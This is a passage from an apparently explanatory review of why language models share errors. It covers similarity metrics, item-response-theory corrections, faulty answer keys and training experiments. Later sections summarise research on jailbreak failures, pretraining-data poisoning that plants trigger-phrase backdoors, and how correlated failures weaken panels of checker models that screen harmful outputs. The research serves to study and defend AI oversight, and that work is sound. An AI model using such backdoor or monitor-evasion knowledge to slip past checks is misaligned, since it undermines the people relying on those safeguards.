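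More accurate models were more similar to their peers. This held on both sets of questions, in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It also held when Goel and colleagues measured similarity with error consistency, or with a version of CAPA that compares all the models in a band at once. A measure of the distance between the models' probabilities, which does not correct for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

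This is an association across models that existed at the end of 2024. They went up to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B and included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The more accurate models were also generally newer and larger, and their developers had probably collected more of the same web pages, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the models alike. Goel and colleagues say that they did not establish causes. CAPA's null model also assumes that all questions are equally hard and all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, and some of the similarity might disappear under a null model without those assumptions.

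Part of the rise in similarity was probably inevitable. Models that guess at random cannot share mistakes more often than chance, and some of the 130 models had only 160 million parameters, so they may have done little better than guess on ten-option questions. If so, the rise from the lowest band partly reflects a change from guessing to answering. A continued rise among models that all score well above chance would be more worrying.

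Two models that both favour the letter A when unsure will also share some wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, even if they share no false belief. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that a preference for certain answer letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models beyond overall skill. The preference stayed with the letters when the options changed order. But the pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unlikely to explain much of the agreement between strong models.

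Rising similarity also doesn't mean that joint failures become more common. Two models that are each wrong half the time, with an error correlation of 0.1, are both wrong on 27.5% of questions. The two checkers in the earlier example have a higher correlation of 0.4, but each is wrong only 10% of the time, so they are both wrong on 4.6%.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Goel and colleagues' comparison with the models of 2026, so it is unknown whether similarity has kept rising with capability. But several newer studies show that leading models still make many of the same mistakes.

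The broadest of these studies is Tieman and Markou (2026), *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they took every combination of answers in which at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. Their null model is stricter than the earlier ones. It uses the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, so agreement on a wrong answer that is common across models does not count as excess agreement for the pair. It does not correct for models failing together more often on hard questions.

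After this correction, the excess averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This figure cannot be compared with the CAPA values or the 34% and 40% calculated from Kim and colleagues' figures, because the denominators and null models differ. It does show that shared wrong answers are still more common than expected by chance in a group that includes models from 2026. Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy but did not report whether more accurate pairs had a larger excess. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) offers a hint from models acting as judges, whose errors did not necessarily become more independent as accuracy rose.

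Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested leading models of late 2025 on research tasks. Their benchmark, SDE, has 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios, such as planning a molecule's synthesis or working out its structure from a spectrum. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do well and badly in the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the scores of any two of these models had a correlation above 0.8.

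The correlation across scenarios is weaker evidence of shared errors than it looks. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning syntheses and 23% on working out structures from one kind of spectrum. If another model had the same two scores, the correlation would be high even if the two models' mistakes within each scenario were independent. Song and colleagues also report that the four models made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about synthesising a class of porous materials, but they don't say how many shared mistakes to expect by chance. They also collected the 86 questions on which the top models did worst, and GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5, correctly answered 9 that every other model missed. A model that used more computation therefore avoided some failures that had looked common to all leading models.

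In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper also gives no baseline, and 33%, the chance of picking a particular wrong option out of three, may not be the right one. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed automatically counts as 100%, and two models picking wrong options at random would average 67%.

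Manrique and colleagues also found that the strongest models clustered together in their answers, regardless of which company made them. They measured similarity over all answers, including correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 86.9% correctly, so the two must have agreed on at least 77%. The cluster may therefore reflect only the models' high accuracy.

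*ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the questions that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got right. This figure, which would leave a second checker almost nothing to add, may be a poor estimate of error correlation. The benchmark's developers had removed every question that three other models all answered correctly, and such filtering can badly distort correlations. Two of those three models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.07. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, had a correlation above 0.9 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that the choice of questions strongly affected the high correlations too.

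Errors are also harder to study in better models because there are fewer of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only about 29 of the Colombian questions, so it can share at most about 29 errors with any other model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), one comparison between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model rested on 12 questions, too few to show whether their agreement exceeded chance. The remaining errors may also come from the benchmark rather than the models. When experts regraded CMT-Benchmark, a set of physics problems, for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they traced 30 of 32 apparent errors to the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer a question correctly will appear to share an error.

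Other results show that leading models can still solve questions that others miss. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tracks joint failures on 100 mathematics questions. In the first round, every model failed the same 41. In September 2026, seven newer models in nine configurations left only 4 unsolved, although the rounds differed in the number of models and attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 15 questions in that round, and the other configurations together solved 11 of them. The 4 unsolved questions are still more than independence would suggest, since nine independent configurations that each missed 25 questions, as Claude Opus 5 did, would almost certainly have left none.

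Models can also fail at the same task in different ways. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models each attempted a four-stage physics task five times. Claude Opus 4.7 failed twice, both times at the second stage. GPT-5.5 failed three times, always at the fourth stage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed four times, mostly at the first. Comparing their work stage by stage would have shown that they disagreed. But this was a single task with only 15 attempts.

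### Answers without options

Models also share errors on open-ended questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, which means roughly estimating quantities that are hard to look up. Although these questions have no answer options or letters for models to prefer, the models overestimated and underestimated on the same questions, and errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, 30 estimates are equivalent to 1.65 independent votes. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

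Open-ended writing is a separate matter. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett reported in 2025 that language models' responses to creative tasks are much more similar to one another than "human responses are to each other" (quoted by Kim and colleagues). According to Tieman and Markou, *Artificial Hivemind*, published the same year by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that a single model repeats itself and that different models give responses with similar meanings.

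When two models tell the same joke, neither has made a mistake, so the similarity does not add to the evidence of correlated errors. Similar wording is also a poor guide to shared errors on tasks where mistakes are possible. Two solutions to a problem may match almost word for word but differ in the number that determines whether they are correct, and two essays in quite different styles may repeat the same false claim.

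Tieman and Markou tested whether models that respond similarly to open-ended prompts also share more wrong answers. They gave their 38 models 100 open-ended prompts from Jiang and colleagues' work, collected 50 responses to each prompt from every model, and used software to measure how close the responses were in meaning. The average excess of shared wrong answers on the ten benchmarks was 0.141 among the pairs of models whose responses were closest in meaning and 0.139 among the pairs whose responses were furthest apart.

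A different comparison of the same texts did predict shared errors. A compression program stores two texts in less space if they contain the same patterns, so the space saved measures how much they have in common. Tieman and Markou calculated this for each pair of models and removed the part they could predict from the same texts with their characters scrambled, which left similarity in how the models put text together. The excess of shared wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. In principle, an operator could use this measure, without questions that have known answers, to look for models that fail differently. But the association is modest, with a correlation of about −0.22 once accuracy and meaning are held fixed, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a panel chosen this way makes fewer mistakes.

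## Whether shared difficulty explains the agreement

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both measured agreement against null models that treat every question as equally hard. Real exams mix easy and hard questions, so two models with nothing in common will still tend to miss the same hard ones. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about separately written programs. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-analysed the same leaderboards with a null model that lets questions differ in difficulty, and most of the excess correlation went away. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and Kim and colleagues' study.

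### Item response theory

The new null model comes from item response theory (IRT), a branch of psychological testing that tries to separate how able a test-taker is from how hard the questions are. In the version that Jo and colleagues used, each language model has an ability, and each question has two numbers of its own, a and d:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

As before, Φ turns a score into a probability. Easier questions have a higher d. The discrimination, a, sets how much ability matters on a question. The theory assumes that once these numbers are fixed, knowing one model's answer to a question doesn't help predict another's.

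Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of question, both with a = 1. The easy kind has d = 1.28 and the hard kind has d = −1.28. A model of ability 0 answers 90% of the easy questions correctly and 10% of the hard ones. Two independent models of ability 0 are both right on 81% of the easy questions and both wrong on 81% of the hard ones. Over the whole test, each model is right half the time, but the two are both right or both wrong on 82% of the questions. A null model that uses only their accuracy predicts 50%, which gives an error correlation of 0.64. IRT predicts the full 82%, so there is no excess agreement.

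The questions' real difficulties aren't known in advance, so software estimates them from the models' answers. It adjusts each model's ability and each question's parameters until the predicted chances of a correct answer fit the record as well as possible. The analyst then subtracts each prediction from the actual result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and checks whether the differences, called residuals, still rise and fall together for any pair of models.

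### The leaderboards with difficulty included

Jo and colleagues analysed 72 models from Helm and 451 from Hugging Face. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so Helm's 14,042 four-option questions became 56,168 items. A model scored a point for choosing a right option or for not choosing a wrong one. A wrong option that many models choose therefore counts as a difficult item, which lets the null model account for shared wrong answers as well as joint failures.

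Treating every item as equally difficult produced correlations slightly higher than those from the methods of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Scoring whole questions instead of separate options made little difference.

The method itself produces part of the result, whose simplest reading is that the models agree because of the questions and not because of anything they have in common. If nearly every model misses a question, the software rates the question as hard, and the models' residuals on it nearly cancel out. If they cancelled exactly on every question, the average correlation among 72 models with equally variable residuals would be −1/71, however alike the models were. After such a correction, an analyst can still see that some pairs are more alike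 than others, but can hardly detect a mistake that all the models share.

Jo and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, however closely the models agree, some null model with independent answers reproduces it exactly. With two language models, there are only four kinds of question: both models get it right, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. A null model can give each language model a 100% or 0% chance of success on each kind. It then predicts every answer perfectly and leaves no residuals to correlate. With m language models, at most 2^m kinds are needed.

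No analyst would use such a null model deliberately, but milder ones can come close to it. One natural extension gives each language model several abilities, perhaps one for mathematics and one for writing. As Jo and colleagues raised the number of abilities to 64, the unexplained correlation fell towards zero on both leaderboards. They conclude that analysts should decide beforehand, on theoretical grounds, what a null model may explain. If two language models fail together because they learned from the same web pages, one analyst might treat that as expected, while another might want to measure it.

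### How similar models hide their similarity

The second experiment shows that the result depends heavily on which models are compared. If a leaderboard consisted of three copies of one model, all three would get each question right or all three would get it wrong, so the software would label every question very easy or very hard. The residuals would then vanish, and the identical models would look independent.

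Something close to this happened with Helm when Jo and colleagues fitted the null model to OpenAI's models alone. Those models appeared uncorrelated, although they probably share designs and training data. The correlations among them rose as the researchers added other companies' models to the fit. The added models' answers differed from those of OpenAI's models, which showed that some questions were hard for OpenAI's models in particular rather than for models in general.

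Jo and colleagues saw the same pattern in models they trained themselves, 57 small programs that predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone. Their similarity emerged only after the researchers added programs of other types and then 25 artificial ones that succeeded or failed at random.

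The small residual correlations on Helm could mean that the models err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are all too alike for the method to show whether they do. Jo and colleagues could not determine which. They also fitted a version with two abilities per model, but on Helm both abilities collapsed into a single scale that closely followed accuracy, so this version did not settle the question.

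On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters that were largely unrelated to accuracy. Specialisation did not seem to explain the clusters, because they didn't match differences in scores by type of question. They better matched who had contributed the models, which family the models belonged to and how they had been developed. Jo and colleagues concluded that this leaderboard does contain some real common structure. Operators have reason to care about this kind of similarity because models from outside a cluster might fail on different questions.

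### Difficulty measured by people

Measuring difficulty without using the models can avoid the circularity. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Kohli treated the most common human label as the right answer and measured difficulty by how much the people disagreed.

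The nine models' majority vote was right on 72% of the pairs, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Kohli sorted the pairs into three bands by human disagreement and estimated that difficulty explained only 6.8% of this shortfall. With ten narrower bands, the estimate rose to 13.5%. On two further datasets of the same kind, difficulty still left about two thirds or more of the shortfall unexplained, even with ten bands.

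A shuffling test gave a similar result. Within each band, Kohli randomly reassigned each model's errors to different sentence pairs, which preserved the model's error rate in that band but removed any other connection between its errors and those of the other models. The average error correlation was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near 0.39. The models also failed together where people had little trouble. On the 179 pairs for which at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

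The two controls measure different things, so these figures need not contradict those of Jo and colleagues. If almost everyone finds a sentence pair obvious but all nine models get it wrong, Kohli's method classes the pair as easy and counts the shared failure as excess correlation. IRT fitted to the models' answers would class the same pair as hard, and the excess would disappear. There are probably many such pairs, because the models had a common bias. On the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, about half of the mistakes were wrongly labelling a pair as a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the answers in the key.

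The human measure also has weaknesses. Three bands, or even ten, are much coarser than a separate difficulty for every item, and the share of agreement explained doubled when Kohli made the bands narrower. Disagreement among people also reflects ambiguity, which is different from difficulty, since a hard sum can have an answer that everybody eventually accepts. Kohli acknowledges that where the annotators were split, the majority label may be a preference rather than a fact. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. Overall, Kohli's control probably explains too little of the agreement, while a difficulty fitted to the models' own answers can explain too much.

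### Faulty answer keys

Some of the agreement may come from wrong answer keys, which make models that answer correctly appear to share an error. A question with a wrong key gets an extremely high difficulty estimate under item response theory (IRT).

This problem grows as models improve. Suppose 3% of the answer keys are wrong and a model answers all of those questions correctly. Faulty keys then make up a tenth of its apparent errors if it is marked wrong on 30% of the test, and half if it is marked wrong on 6%.

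Faulty keys have an even larger effect on agreement. Suppose two models take a test with four options per question, and their real errors are independent and fall on wrong options at random. Without faulty keys, they would choose the same option on 33% of the questions that both miss. If 3% of the keys were wrong, the figure would be 52% for two models marked wrong on 30% of the test, 63% for two marked wrong on 22%, and 98% for two marked wrong on 6%. Shared errors would appear to rise steeply with capability even though the models had no real errors in common beyond chance. For comparison, Kim and colleagues estimated that agreement on Helm rises by nearly 14 points when both models are one standard deviation more accurate.

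That calculation is an extreme case, since it assumes that the models always give the true answer when the answer key is wrong. It also ignores hard questions, which add real joint failures and so reduce the share caused by faulty keys. How much of the rise is an artefact depends on how common faulty keys are and on whether models give the true answer to the affected questions.

In advanced physics, faulty marking can account for most apparent errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that physicists reviewed questions from three publicly sourced benchmarks on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. They attributed 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or its grading software, and 4 to the model. One grader rejected the answer P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. A grader this strict rejects the same correct answer from every model that writes it that way.

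On the physics part of another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the experts' corrections, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 47% to 76%. The corrected test had only 116 of the original 202 questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, any correlation between the two models' errors on the original version would largely have reflected flaws in the test.

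Other benchmarks have fewer flaws. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, four of which test how well models choose the better of several responses. Stronger models match the key more often when a question is sound and less often when its key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once assuming that an arbitrarily strong model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would, and flagged the 874 questions that the second assumption fitted better. About 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. In one flagged question, about business etiquette in Japan, the supposedly better response stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

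Those flagged and defective questions make up nearly 4% of the roughly 19,000 that Land and Bikel fitted, so the 3% in the example is realistic. But they decided which keys were wrong using GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, this procedure can mark a correct key as wrong. They also found errors that benchmark builders had copied from older datasets, so the same wrong key may affect several benchmarks.

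Agreement among models is a useful reason to recheck an answer key but poor proof that the key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models that answer questions about images. On 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. That is roughly the rate of faulty labels that an earlier human check had found in the same benchmark. But *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspect questions that found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

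The most direct test is to remove the questions with suspect answer keys and measure the shared error again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did this for rough numerical estimates, and removing 5.5% of the questions changed the shared error by only 5.3%. But bad keys should matter least for small models like these, which make many errors of their own. Running the same test on strong models would show how much of the rise in shared error with capability is real. Until someone does, the rise among the most accurate models deserves more suspicion than the finding that ordinary models share errors.

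### Letters, prompts and random seeds

The way researchers run a test can also make errors look connected. Ali looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, which might reveal knowledge the models lack. As a check, he had single models answer the same questions repeatedly. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so no such groups should appear, and none did in 12 runs with independently drawn answers.

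They did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. A draw that favours the letter B at a certain point in the reply then favours it for every question whose answer comes at that point. They also appeared when all the questions in a pass followed the same worked examples, because Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters.

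In Ali's comparison of 24 models, the letter preference came mainly from the very small Llama-3.2-1B. To remove it, he moved the options through all four positions and gave a model credit only for questions it answered correctly every time. Only a marginal excess over a one-ability IRT model remained, and it disappeared when he kept just one model from each group of near-duplicates, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. With letter preferences removed, skill and difficulty could account for almost everything the test detected. However, the test is not very sensitive. In simulations, it detected a second ability half as important as the first only about a fifth of the time. It also records only whether an answer was right, so it cannot show that two models chose the same wrong option.

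Larger models can have letter habits too. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, one of the two question sets that Goel and colleagues used. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers out of 5,761. But on one task, about humorous edits to names, one version did about 30 points better when the right answer was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. An IRT model with a single ability cannot represent this, because it gives the more able model a better chance on every question. Two models will look more alike than they are if they favour the same letter, and less alike if they favour different letters. Luo and colleagues found that the grouping by answer was weaker when they scored the text of the options instead of the letters.

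Some agreement remains after correcting for how often each model gives each wrong letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* makes this correction with a null model when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%), compared with an expected 31%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet chose the same wrong option on 71% of the questions they both missed, compared with an expected 38%. The samples are tiny, and the null model doesn't account for tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key. On one question, all the models answered D, but the key listed B.

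### When the cause matters

An engineer could reply that most of this dispute doesn't matter in practice, because a second checker that fails on the same hard inputs as the first gives no protection on them, whatever the reason. Suppose the questions in the IRT example are harmful outputs and a wrong answer is a miss. Each checker then misses half of the outputs, and 41% get past both, so the second checker catches only 9 of every 50 that the first missed. Under IRT, the two checkers' errors show no excess correlation, but adding the second checker helps the user little more than adding a copy of the first would.

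An operator can count joint failures like these without choosing a null model, provided the answer key is sound. Gorecki and Hardt (2025) made a similar count in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, testing 50 models on six prediction tasks to see whether they behaved like a single decision-maker when judging individuals. The models were measurably similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety, even within a single model. These results are reassuring for someone who can apply to many institutions that use different models. They are less informative about a panel of two or three checkers, which can all fail together much more easily than dozens can.

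The cause matters when an operator wants to improve the panel. If an input is hard for every available model, replacing one company's checker with another's will help little, and the operator may need a stronger model, a person or a different kind of test, such as running the code instead of reading it. If the failures come from a common origin, like that of the Hugging Face clusters, a model from elsewhere might catch them. If people find the inputs easy, as with Kohli's 179 sentence pairs, a human reviewer could help even where another model would not. Failures that come from a faulty answer key require only a better benchmark, and a preference for the letter A does harm only when a judge has to choose between answers labelled A and B.

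## What training experiments show about the causes

Comparing finished models can show that two of them make similar errors, but it rarely shows why. Two models from one company usually share data, design and post-training, and models from rival companies were trained on many of the same web pages. To separate these causes, researchers need to train models that differ in only one respect. That is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

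### The same data in a different run

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied data and chance separately. They started with 75 models of about 1 billion parameters each, three pretrained on each of 25 text collections. The three models for each collection differed only in random seed, which set the initial parameter values and the order of the text. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time, which produced 150 models.

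They tested all 150 on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to elicit responses that a model's safety training should prevent. From 20 responses to each prompt, they estimated how often each model failed to refuse it. These failure rates correspond to θ in Littlewood and Miller's formula, and the correlation between two models' rates shows whether they tend to fail on the same prompts.

Failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 between models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models that shared only their pretraining data, and 0.779 between models with different data. Using a new run on the same data lowered the correlation about five times as much as the further change to different data did.

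Even sharing a seed made little difference. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on other hardware, the correlation with the original was only about 0.84. Different processors carry out the same calculations in slightly different ways, and the differences probably add up over a long run. Two models seem to fail on almost exactly the same jailbreaks when both descend from one trained model. A main model and a checker adapted from the same freely available model are therefore likely to have little independence.

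Shared data could still be harmful. Even models with different data had a high correlation, at 0.779. Part of it comes from the prompts, because the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. Part may come from the design and safety training that all 150 models shared.

The different datasets may also have overlapped heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three large open collections. A version of DCLM was the main collection in the jailbreak study. If most of the other 24 collections also came from Common Crawl, the study mainly compared ways of filtering one archive, and it can't show how differently models would fail if trained on entirely different text.

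Data had more influence on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed on. The choice of collection accounted for about half of the variation in average failure rates, and the pretraining run for about a third.

Chance affects benchmark scores too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters whose pretraining differed only in the seed. Their accuracy varied greatly, even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. So if two companies each release one model from a single pretraining run, comparing those models can't separate the effect of their data from chance. But chance may matter less for knowledge than for refusals. If a false statement appears on thousands of web pages, models from two runs over those pages will probably both learn it.

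### A few hundred documents

A shared archive is more dangerous if a small amount of text can change every model trained on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that would make a model produce gibberish only when the input contained a certain phrase.

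A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this dilution did not stop the poison from working.

The result suggests that the shared archive could be a common cause of failure for a panel of models. The same few hundred pages could create the same backdoor in models of different sizes from different companies. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, because each model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase, and then all of them could fail at once.

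The poisoned pages would first have to reach the training data. Souly and colleagues inserted theirs directly, whereas Graf and colleagues estimated how much text an outsider could get through a developer's filters. They simulated comments on public web pages and ran the pages through the steps that produced the Dolma 3 dataset. About 0.13% of the pages in the crawl could have carried such a comment into Dolma 3, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the dataset. Other developers filter differently, so some poisoned pages would reach only some of the models.

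Later training also weakens the effect. In another of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor slowly faded as training continued on clean text. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then trained them to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. The 250 pages used in the backdoor experiment may not be enough to spread a false belief to every model, because other pages usually contradict a false claim, whereas a trigger phrase can be a string that appears nowhere else.

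### Instruction tuning and architecture

Goel and colleagues investigated why more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They divided their 130 models into base models, which had only been pretrained, and instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further on examples of requests and good responses. Similarity rose with accuracy in both groups, but more steeply among the tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction datasets.

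Goel and colleagues also tested whether a different architecture would make models less alike. Most language models are transformers, which relate each token directly to the tokens before it. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with each token. They compared a Mamba model and a transformer, both from the Falcon family, with each other and with two transformers from other developers. All had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the CAPA for these pairs, which is 0 when two models agree no more than independent models would.

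| Pair of models | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Every pair of models was more similar after instruction tuning. No pair had zero similarity, so changing the architecture did not remove it. Goel and colleagues concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning, partly because the two Falcon base models were the most similar base pair despite their different architectures.

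The same figures can be read more hopefully, as very slight evidence that models with different architectures make less similar errors. The Mamba model's CAPA with both Llama and Mistral was less than half the Falcon transformer's. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models with the same base architecture agree more often when both are wrong. But the comparison includes only one Mamba model, and the two Falcon models may have differed in accuracy or training data as well as in architecture.

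The increase in CAPA after instruction tuning may be partly due to greater confidence, because CAPA depends on the models' probabilities as well as their answers. Suppose two models always prefer the same option and are right on 60% of four-option questions. If each puts 70% on its preferred option and 10% on each of the others, their CAPA is 0.31. If each puts 100% on its preferred option, their CAPA is 1, even though their answers are the same. If instruction tuning makes models more confident, it would raise CAPA even if they shared no new mistakes. Comparing only the top answers of the base and tuned models would show how much of the increase this explains.

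### What a student model inherits

In distillation, a student model can learn its teacher's wrong answers. Goel and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks with two possible answers. They looked at test questions that the teacher got wrong but the student got right after training on correct labels. When the student was trained on the teacher's labels instead, it got 28% of these questions wrong. Because each question had only two possible answers, the student's wrong answers were the same as the teacher's.

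Training on a different half of the correct labels also changed about 10% of a model's answers, so the teacher probably doesn't account for all of the 28%. The rest is probably due to the teacher's influence, though the questions the teacher missed may also be harder than average, which would make a model more likely to get them wrong for other reasons.

A model can also inherit a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In one example described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, and it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

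Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start with the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, each training step on the teacher's output then moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. They also found that the trait mostly failed to pass between different base models.

Later experiments showed that sharing a base model greatly helps a trait pass from teacher to student but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining text, or both. They pretrained some of the models themselves so that they could vary the starting parameters alone. They trained students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and control students on numbers from unbiased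 models. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and how large the rise was among those students.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters but not text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Text order but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
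| Neither starting parameters nor text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all of a model's parameters. This counts against the idea that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and the researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, while the Llama student's rate rose from zero to only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the difference. The student seems to learn a direction in the teacher's internal activity that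 pushes answers towards the trait. This direction helps predict the teacher's numbers, but much of it is specific to one model, so it fits other models less well.

The limits are weaker when the student learns from more than numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary language. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way for developers to make a small model from a large one. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a separate test, removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the effect, so much of the preference was passing through the names themselves.

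None of these experiments measured whether the student and teacher shared more wrong answers afterwards, and a fondness for cats or bears is not an error. They do show that deleting bad content from synthetic data may not keep a teacher's flaws out of a student. The risk is greatest within a company, where the student may have the same base model as the teacher and can learn from the teacher's full probabilities. When a company trains on the output of another company's model, it usually sees only the text, and the base models differ. Mistakes in that text can still pass directly to the student, and outsiders can't easily judge how much of this training happens.

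### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Another possible cause would operate even if developers shared no data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. Two networks have similar representations if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. For instance, if both have learned what fruit is, apples should be closer to oranges than to lorries in each.

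Huh and colleagues reported that larger language models were more similar to image models in this sense, although the language models had learned from text and the image models from pictures. They argued that text and pictures reflect the same world, and that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer ways there are to perform them all.

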